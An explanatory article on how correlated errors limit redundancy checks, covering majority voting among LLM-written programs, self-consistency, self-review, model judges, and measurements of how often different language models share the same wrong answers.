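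Two conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and most of the faulty programs got one or both wrong. The right test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The circumcircle can be much larger if the points are nearly in line. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a program with this mistake reports that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

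Programs written in different languages or by different agents still often failed on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the circumcircle error less well than another of their examples, in which the specification did not say which of two methods to use for measuring an angle, and the methods gave different results after rounding. Whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question, but the programs used the wrong geometry to check. A clearer specification could warn against using the circumcircle, but only if its author expected the mistake.

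Majority voting appeared to help a lot. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. In 68% of the groups, the majority was never wrong.

### One bad program and one shared mistake

Two causes explain nearly all of these averages. The breakdown below is inferred from the totals in the paper. Ron and colleagues did not publish it, but it reproduces their main results.

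| Number of programs | Inputs each program fails on |
|---|---|
| 27 | None |
| 2 | The same 10 |
| 16 | The same 419 |
| 1 | 435 others |
| 1 | 969, including the shared 419 |
| 1 | 10,469, including the shared 419 |

The failures add up to 18,597, an average of 387 per program. The worst program accounts for 56% of them, and without it the average falls to 173.

The failures that remain after voting come almost entirely from the 419 shared inputs, which are probably the ones where the circumcircle mistake matters. Eighteen programs fail on these inputs, and 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three (31%) include at least two of them. Each of those groups fails on all 419 inputs, so the average across all groups should be about 0.31 × 419, or 130, which is close to the published average of 131.

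Voting removed nearly all the failures peculiar to the worst program, because no other program shared them. It helped little on the 419 inputs, where 37.5% of single programs and 31% of majorities were wrong. If the worst program had not been in the experiment, voting would have lowered the average only from 173 failures to 123, an improvement of 29% rather than the threefold one the published averages suggest.

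The worst program also makes the failures look less correlated than they were. It failed so often that, by chance alone, it should have failed on the same input as other programs about 85 times, out of the 115 shared failures that independence predicted for all 48 programs. The very large excess of shared failures among the Pascal programs and among the Rust programs is closer to what happens among good programs.

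Larger groups would have done better, but the improvement with size would have been slow. In 27% of the possible groups of five, the majority is wrong on the 419 inputs. A vote of all 48 programs would never have been wrong, because 30 of them handled those inputs correctly. If 30 programs had made the same mistake, the full vote would have been wrong on all 419.

Comparing programs is more useful here than counting votes. If two programs run side by side and stop when they disagree, both are wrong on the 419 inputs in only 14% of the possible pairs. A developer could also run many versions on random inputs before choosing one, and investigate each disagreement. The circumcircle mistake would be hard to miss, since the programs split 30 to 18. Ron and colleagues suggest a similar use, using shared failures to find the parts of a specification that need rewriting.

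All these figures come from one specification and one program per configuration. Running the same agents again would probably produce different counts, and a single program as bad as the worst one can change an average a lot.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A larger study from July 2026 shows which kinds of variety help most. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 programming contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then formed groups of three and five from the rest and combined each group's outputs by voting.

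Voting raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. To separate the effect of shared errors from the quality of the programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much each group would have gained if its members had failed independently. The table shows how much of that gain voting actually achieved.

| Programs in the group | Groups of three | Groups of five |
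|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| All in the same language | 37% | 37% |
| All from the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Mixing languages or prompts also gave 44%, so the benefit of varying a feature is the difference between 44% and the figure for groups that shared that feature. Changing the model added 17 to 20 percentage points, changing the language added 7, and changing the prompt added only 2 or 3. Asking a model to be unconventional did little to change where it failed.

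Some combinations of models did much better. Groups that mixed GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose errors overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But a group can achieve a large share of the possible gain and still be less reliable than its stronger model alone. Even the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems without error, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. In a group of three, two programs from a weaker model can outvote one from a stronger model.

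Programs that fail on different inputs may still contain the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs were partly correct, with 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most of the 34 made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A team that compared only the patterns would have overestimated how diverse the programs were.

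The measure of independence assumes that all tests are equally hard, so part of the correlation comes from difficult tests, as Eckhardt and Lee's result predicts. Nogueira and colleagues therefore analyzed boundary cases separately and found even more overlap in them. The results also depend on the choice of problems, because the study left out those that almost every program solved or failed. It also left out the largest models, and GPT-OSS and several others it tested were well behind the best models of 2026. Stronger models overlapped less with other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

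### When correlated versions are worth having

Voting among several programs can be worth the expense even when their failures overlap a good deal. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argues that several versions are more reliable than one good version and cost less in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. With a fixed budget, a company can pay for three programs of ordinary quality or one excellent program, and he expects the three to do better even though they share some mistakes.

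Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs became more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst programs from the 1986 data one at a time. With all 27 programs, groups of three were 19 times as reliable as single programs. The advantage fell to 11 times when the worst program was removed and to 7 times when the worst four were removed. It then rose, reaching 92 times once 15 programs had been removed.

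A second experiment, with 20 programs, mostly showed the opposite. Voting was only about twice as reliable as a single program when single programs failed on 38 inputs in a million, but 64 times as reliable when they failed on 6,387 in a million. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but together the results show that nobody can assume the benefit will grow as programs become more reliable.

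The programs from the 2026 replication fit the less hopeful pattern. They were more reliable on average than the students' programs, but voting made them only three times better, or 1.4 times when the worst program was excluded. The Shape of Code warns against crediting AI with the lower error rate, because human programmers in later studies also made far fewer errors than the 1986 students.

Coding agents change the costs in Hatton's argument. Three teams cost about three times as much as one, while an agent can write another version for very little. The remaining costs are running every version on every input and paying someone to investigate the disagreements. Isolating human teams can also do harm. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because the rules needed to keep teams apart would have limited discussion between software and system engineers, which is an important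 way to catch mistakes in the requirements.

Whether to vote or pick one program depends largely on whether the right answers are available for testing. With a trusted reference program, a company could have found one of the 27 faultless programs in the replication and would have gained nothing by adding others. In the contest study, it could have found that GPT-OSS did best alone. Without a reference, the company might unknowingly pick the worst program, and voting limits the harm from a bad choice. The worst single program in the replication failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419.

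## Using a second model, or a second attempt, as the check

Voting among programs works only for tasks that a program can do. A tenant who asks a language model whether her lease lets her sublet has no formula to recompute and no certificate to test. She can still get a second answer from the same model or a different one and compare the two.

A second attempt by the same model removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but usually repeats the ones the model makes consistently. A different model can catch more of these consistent mistakes if it is good enough at the task.

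The tenant could check the answer in four ways.

| Check | What the checker sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency: ask the same model several times and take the most common answer | The lease and the question | A full solution for each attempt |
| Self-review: ask the model to look for mistakes in its answer | The lease, the question and its own answer | One review, plus any revision |
| Solving afresh: put the question to a different model | The lease and the question | A full solution, plus a comparison |
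| Model judge: ask a model whether the answer is right | The lease, the question and the proposed answer | One review |

Solving afresh usually costs more than a judge's verdict, but the proposed answer cannot influence a checker that never sees it.

### Asking one model several times

A model's attempts differ because it chooses each token partly at random. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), taking the most common of 40 answers raised the score of Google's PaLM model on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

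The arithmetic is the same as for a vote among programs. With two possible answers and attempts that are each right with probability p, a vote of five is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table adds larger votes.

| One attempt | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% right | 32% | 15% | 2% |

Voting selects the answer the model gives most often. If the model misreads the subletting clause in four attempts out of ten, voting nearly always corrects the mistake, but if it misreads the clause in six out of ten, voting makes the mistake nearly certain.

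Voting among a model's repeated answers can help on some questions and hurt on others in the same test. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports results for two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised Qwen's average score from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it made a right answer less likely on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The averages still rose because the gains on a few questions were large.

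If a question has many possible answers, a model that is right only 30% of the time can still have the right answer as its most common one across repeated attempts, as long as its wrong answers are scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how scattered they are in two Qwen3 models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. On a set of 500 math problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. This rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons across models and tests.

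Reasoning therefore makes wrong answers harder to outvote but also rarer. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14%. On the math problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to attempts in which the model seemed more confident. In 280 combinations of method, model and test, this never beat a plain vote by more than chance could explain.

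A better way to choose among attempts can help only if one of them is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 contest problems to three open models and took a majority vote over each model's 16 attempts at a problem. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 attempts only 43% of the time.

Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers and replaced the voted answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. Eight more reasoning attempts by the same model rarely changed the result. Having the model write eight programs and run them worked better. When six programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per 100 cases and spoiled none. The experiment does not show whether running code caused the improvement.

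Some systems give the checker its own computing tools. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a theoretical physics system in which a separate model receives one step of a solution, along with the earlier steps it depends on, and can use its tools to re-derive quantities. The system withholds the final answer until the whole solution passes a review.

### Asking a model to review its own answer

Researchers first disagreed about whether self-review helps. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) recounts that a 2023 paper on a method called Self-Refine reported gains, but a 2024 paper found that self-correction without outside feedback did not improve reasoning and often made it worse. The problem persisted in *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, where self-correction by five models without a reasoning mode improved 233 answers and worsened 342.

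Reasoning models do much of this checking before they answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A further round of self-review added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

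Such a phrase doesn't prove that a model checked anything, but other evidence suggests that some do. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B openly corrected errors planted in its reasoning in 43% of grade-school problems and 82% of harder ones. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports consistent gains from self-correction in newer models, with smaller gains from each further round. The errors that stronger models still make may be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one.

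Tanveer compared self-review with review by other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers read the same solutions, and Gemini had one chance to revise each solution that a reviewer rejected. The fourth column below is calculated from Tanveer's counts.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Accepted answers that are wrong | Right after revision |
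|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48% | 52 |
| Gemini itself | 41 | 18 | 17% | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 29% | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 47% | 52 |

Only the improvement from gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant. Self-review could have done serious harm if Gemini had acted on all 18 of its mistaken rejections of correct answers. It kept the original answer in 15 cases and replaced it with a wrong one in the other three.

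The best reviewer depends on what happens after a rejection. If the proposer revises its own work, a reviewer that rarely objects to right answers is safer. If a person examines every rejected answer, self-review did better in this test. It let through 7 wrong answers instead of 21, though the person would have had 59 answers to examine instead of 28. Part of that difference may be because 16% of the reviews from gpt-oss-20b were unreadable and counted as acceptances. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution.

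Other models make the opposite error and accept too many of their own wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a new session. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. They also judged each other's wrong answers without knowing which model had produced them. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A team therefore needs to measure how often a reviewer rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones on the team's own task.

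Reviewing an output in a new session helps only modestly. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to distinguish from the new session's score, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%.

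### Asking a different model to judge

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. If a proposer is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, and it is useless. Lu and colleagues measure what they call verifier gain:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

Suppose a proposer is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 0.54 + 0.12 = 66% of all answers, and 82% of those are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the judge instead accepts 70% of wrong answers, the gain falls to 6 points.

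Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and found the smallest gains when models judged their own answers and the largest when the judge came from a different family of models. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

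Judges helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, where checking an answer can take less work than finding it. They helped less with questions of fact, because a judge can't check a fact it hasn't learned. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size for the best models of 2026.

Choosing among several answers may be easier than accepting or rejecting one. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models usually did better when they picked from a set of candidate answers than when they produced one. Several weak judges can also make the choice together. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) fits curves of accuracy against the number of candidates. On college-level exam questions answered by a model with 8 billion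 parameters, the curves level off at 74% for a majority vote, 81% for a group of judges with equal weight, and 85% for a weighted group. A perfect chooser would reach 99%, so even the weighted group would often pass over a right answer.

Before paying for two models, a company should also test the better one alone. When Ma and Zhang used a stronger model to override a weaker model's vote, the weaker model's score often improved. But when the weaker model was the weakest of their three, the combination was always less accurate than a simple vote among the stronger model's eight answers. As with programs, running both models can still be worthwhile if someone investigates the disagreements.

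Even the strongest models are much better at solving problems than at judging the reasoning in a solution. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to math problems without changing the final answer, for example by deleting an essential step or shuffling the steps. The nine models tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. But GPT-5 recognized only 51.6% of the damaged solutions as flawed, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognized 83.4%. People solved 80.8% of a set of easier problems and recognized 74.5% of the damaged solutions.

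In one problem, a boy has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The damaged solution gave the right answer, 20, but justified it with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain.

When models check a solution, they often work out the answer themselves and then look for it in the solution, so they can miss bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. In tests of four open models, Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that a model had approved and raised the final answer by 1. This reversed 50% to 87% of the verdicts, although the reasoning had not changed. A tenant who only wants to know whether she may sublet might not mind if the check misses bad reasoning, but she would if she planned to send the model's argument to her landlord.

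### Hiding the proposed answer from the checker

Hospitals face the same choice between checking afresh and reviewing someone else's work. Many require a second nurse to check a dose before a child receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works from the original order, and primed if the first nurse shares something that could influence her, such as the dose he calculated. Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2020). Nurses made a primed check for 92.5% of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, and an independent one for only 1% (36 doses).

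Where the rules required double-checks, they were not significantly associated with fewer errors, and each took an average of 6.4 minutes. The study included too few independent checks to show much about them. Other research often doesn't separate independent checks from other double-checks. Of 13 studies reviewed in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, only three reported whether and how they distinguished the two. In simulations, independent checks have caught more errors than a single nurse did, but only among experienced nurses.

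Language models are open to similar influence. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), judges saw a random low score presented as the result of an earlier evaluation. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted a wrong answer at least 20 percentage points more often after seeing it suggested. For GLM-5, the increase was about 7 points.

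Seeing an answer first can sometimes help a model. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) proposes giving a model an arbitrary answer, such as "1", and asking it to test that answer before solving the problem. The test can lead the model to work out what a right answer must satisfy. But a model is much less likely to accept an arbitrary "1" than a plausible mistake.

A model checking its own work can repeat an error even when its first answer is hidden. Jin and colleagues had their models answer the medical questions again without seeing the first answer, and in 79% of the cases where that answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. In the main comparison, this blind check accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the set of questions, while ordinary review of the shown answer accepted 68% to 76%. Hiding the answer prevented anchoring,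 but the model still misread the image in the same way. The experiment did not test whether a different model checks better when the answer is hidden, which a company choosing a second model would need to know.

Jin and colleagues got better results by turning the difference between the first answer and the blind one into a narrower question, such as which side of the chest a shadow is on. The model then looked at the image again without seeing either answer, and its response determined whether the first answer was accepted. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to an average of 40%. The check was still weak, since it judged right and wrong answers correctly only 61% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

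A judge can also solve the problem first and use its own answer as a reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Before You Judge* that this improved judging on a broad knowledge test once the judge could answer more than half of the questions itself. When its own answer was wrong, the judge could reject a correct one.

The checker still needs everything else that bears on the task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more and found that the information a judge received mattered more than which judge was used. On two kinds of task, systems made their answers worse when they revised them using feedback from a judge that lacked the material the answers had to be consistent with. The tenant's second model should therefore get the lease and her question, but not the first model's answer.

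## How often models make the same mistake

A second model that never sees the first model's answer can't copy its mistakes, but both may still make the same mistake independently, such as misreading a clause in a tenant's lease. Researchers study how often this happens by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors.

Even language models built by different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Pairing models from different families reduces this overlap, but using more accurate models often prevents more false agreement.

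### Agreement on wrong answers

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two public collections of multiple-choice answers. In HELM, a collection from Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the other collection, from Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

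This measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong. If two models both miss only one question in 1,000 and choose the same wrong option on it, they score 100%. The error correlation r shows whether two models fail on the same questions, but it counts two different wrong answers as a shared failure.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two ideas. They start from an older measure,

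(c − e) / (1 − e)

where c is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If the actual share is 91%, the measure is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this is the same as r. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

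"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" used CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, to study model judges. Nine models judged written answers from 39 models without an answer key, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against the small Qwen model's 41%.

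### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Suppose n models answer the same questions, their errors all have the same variance v, and every pair has the same error correlation r. The variance of their average error is

(v/n)·(1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent models would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

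The panel is worth all n votes when r is 0 and a single vote when r is 1. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/r, so a panel with r = 0.4 can never be worth more than 2.5 votes. Nine judges are worth two votes when 1 + 8r = 4.5, which makes r about 0.44.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to nine judges from seven model families, with r averaged over all 36 pairs of judges. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.440 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

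The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points worse than the best judge. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli estimates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent.

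Repeated attempts by one model provide even less independent evidence than attempts by different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions asking for rough estimates of quantities. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 was off by 1. Errors in two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 attempts equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. The correlation was 0.591 for different models, raising the equivalent to 1.65.

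A model's attempts at any one question were independent of each other, but they scattered around the same wrong value. Averaging removes the scatter but not the gap between that value and the truth, so teams of 30 attempts reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if each model's errors had also averaged out to zero on every question.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

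The correlation between pairs of models' errors isn't enough to tell how often a whole panel is wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions. The table shows two ways their errors could be distributed, with each row covering a quarter of the questions.

| Quarter of the questions | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C wrong | None wrong |
| 2 | Only A wrong | B and C wrong |
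| 3 | Only B wrong | A and C wrong |
| 4 | Only C wrong | A and B wrong |

In both cases, any two models are both wrong on 25% of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent, so the correlation between any two models' errors is 0. But all three are wrong on 25% of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

If every model fails on a share β of questions, no method that selects one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this and measures how often every model fails. The limit applies to majority votes and to systems that send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, but not to methods that can produce a new answer.

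All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so β, the share of problems that every model fails, was 5.2%. The best model was right 83.6% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers could have added at most 11.2 percentage points. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that every model would fail on only 2.3% of the problems. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models failed on five (7.9%). These estimates are rough because they depend on so few problems. A high β doesn't always mean false agreement, because models that all fail can give different wrong answers, which a comparison would reveal.

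The format of the questions strongly affects how often all models fail on the same one. When Chen gave 52 models 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen then removed the options from 79 questions of the same kind and had five language models grade the written answers. Every model failed on 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%).

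Multiple-choice tests hide shared failures because, with enough models, one of them will often pick the right option by luck. In a test from October 2026, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which they take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if all 15 models chose at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75^15).

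The rest of the Colombian results are stronger evidence of shared error. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with the same average accuracy would have been right at least 98% of the time.

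### Finding shared errors without an answer key

These measurements all need known answers, which a company usually doesn't have for the questions it wants to check. Gorbett and colleagues developed a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing which answers are right. They tested 15 open-weight models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on true-or-false claims from five datasets.

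The method uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. Each model judges the two claims separately, so two models can agree in three relevant ways.

| What both models do | "Smaller" (true) | "Larger" (false) | What someone without the answers can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge both claims correctly | Accept | Reject | The models agree |
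| Contradict themselves | Accept | Accept | Both models have accepted a false claim |
| Reverse the truth | Reject | Accept | The models agree |

A model that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept the two claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

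Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false one. Two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim.

If both models reverse the truth, no contradiction reveals the mistake. They would give the same verdicts if "larger" were true, and then they would be right, so someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell the two situations apart. Asking more models the same two questions doesn't help if they also reverse the truth. Further statistics on the verdicts can't raise the floor either without an assumption about which claims are true.

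The floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreements between the models' written answers, depending on the dataset, partly because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the floor's share fell to between 30% and 78%. In three of the four datasets with opposite claims, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The floor alone was enough to show only that at least 2% to 11% were false.

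The method works worst for consistent models. A model that has learned to give opposite answers to opposite claims rarely contradicts itself, so its floor can be close to zero even if it shares many errors with another model. A low floor is therefore not evidence that two models are independent.

### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether choosing a checker from a different model family prevents false agreement. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

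Using a model from a different family helped only a little because it reduces the false agreement caused by correlation, not the overlap expected from independent errors. When Gorbett and colleagues limited the comparison to the three families with several models, false agreement caused by correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, but the expected overlap rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. The gain of about one percentage point disappeared when they compared only models of similar size.

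False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family is a poor guide to whether it will make a good checker. A company would learn more by testing its chosen pair of models on its own task. With about 800 false claims to test on, it could estimate a false-agreement rate of 9% to within about two percentage points.

Other studies found large overlaps between families. Each of the three most correlated pairs among Kohli's judges combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions. In the Colombian test, models with similar accuracy gave similar answers, regardless of which company made the models.

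### Why models make the same mistakes

Models may share mistakes because they learned from similar text. All 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the typical model changing from overestimates to underestimates at about two million. With this trend removed, different models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Shared training text would produce this correlation, but so would features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. Telling these causes apart would require comparable models trained on different text.

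Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, could also pass on mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A common origin could explain this, but the answers alone can't show whether one model learned from the other. Models with the same base architecture also matched more often on their errors, by 7.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions, but distillation is only one of several things that such models may have in common.

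Other studies show more directly that some wrong answers are especially attractive to models. Manrique and colleagues found that models often missed questions whose right answer was "none of the above" or "both", because they tended to choose a specific, plausible option. Kohli's judges chose "contradiction" too often. When all nine were wrong, about half of their mistakes were "contradiction" answers, though it was the right answer to only 16.5% of the questions. These findings don't explain what makes an option attractive, and the reason could be the training text.

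Ambiguous or faulty questions can make models appear to share a mistake when their answers are right. Of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, two depended on a document that the models didn't receive, one was ambiguous, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on some widely used tests, including the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, faulty questions outnumber the best models' errors. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find questions with a wrong answer key. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had one. Some of the wrong keys came from automatic labeling rules, and others from older datasets that nobody had corrected.

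But faulty questions probably don't explain most of the overlap. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong answer, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Kohli's panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured a higher correlation on their cleanest dataset (0.36) than on their noisiest (0.19).

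*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models' errors were also correlated with those of decision models, a different kind of automated judge. Possible reasons include shared training, an overly literal reading of the grading rules, unwritten conventions, and a reluctance to give top grades, but the data could not distinguish among them.

### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

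Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Their HELM results imply that two models with accuracy one standard deviation above average would give the same wrong answer to more of the questions they both missed than two average models would, by 13.5 percentage points. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, higher accuracy added 5.0 points and a shared company added 6.6.

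Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rose with accuracy across 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

One objection is that stronger models have already mastered the easy questions, so the ones they still miss are hard for all of them. Separately written programs fail on the same inputs for the same reason. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) tests this on HELM and finds that accounting for each question's difficulty reduces the excess correlation between models. But Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

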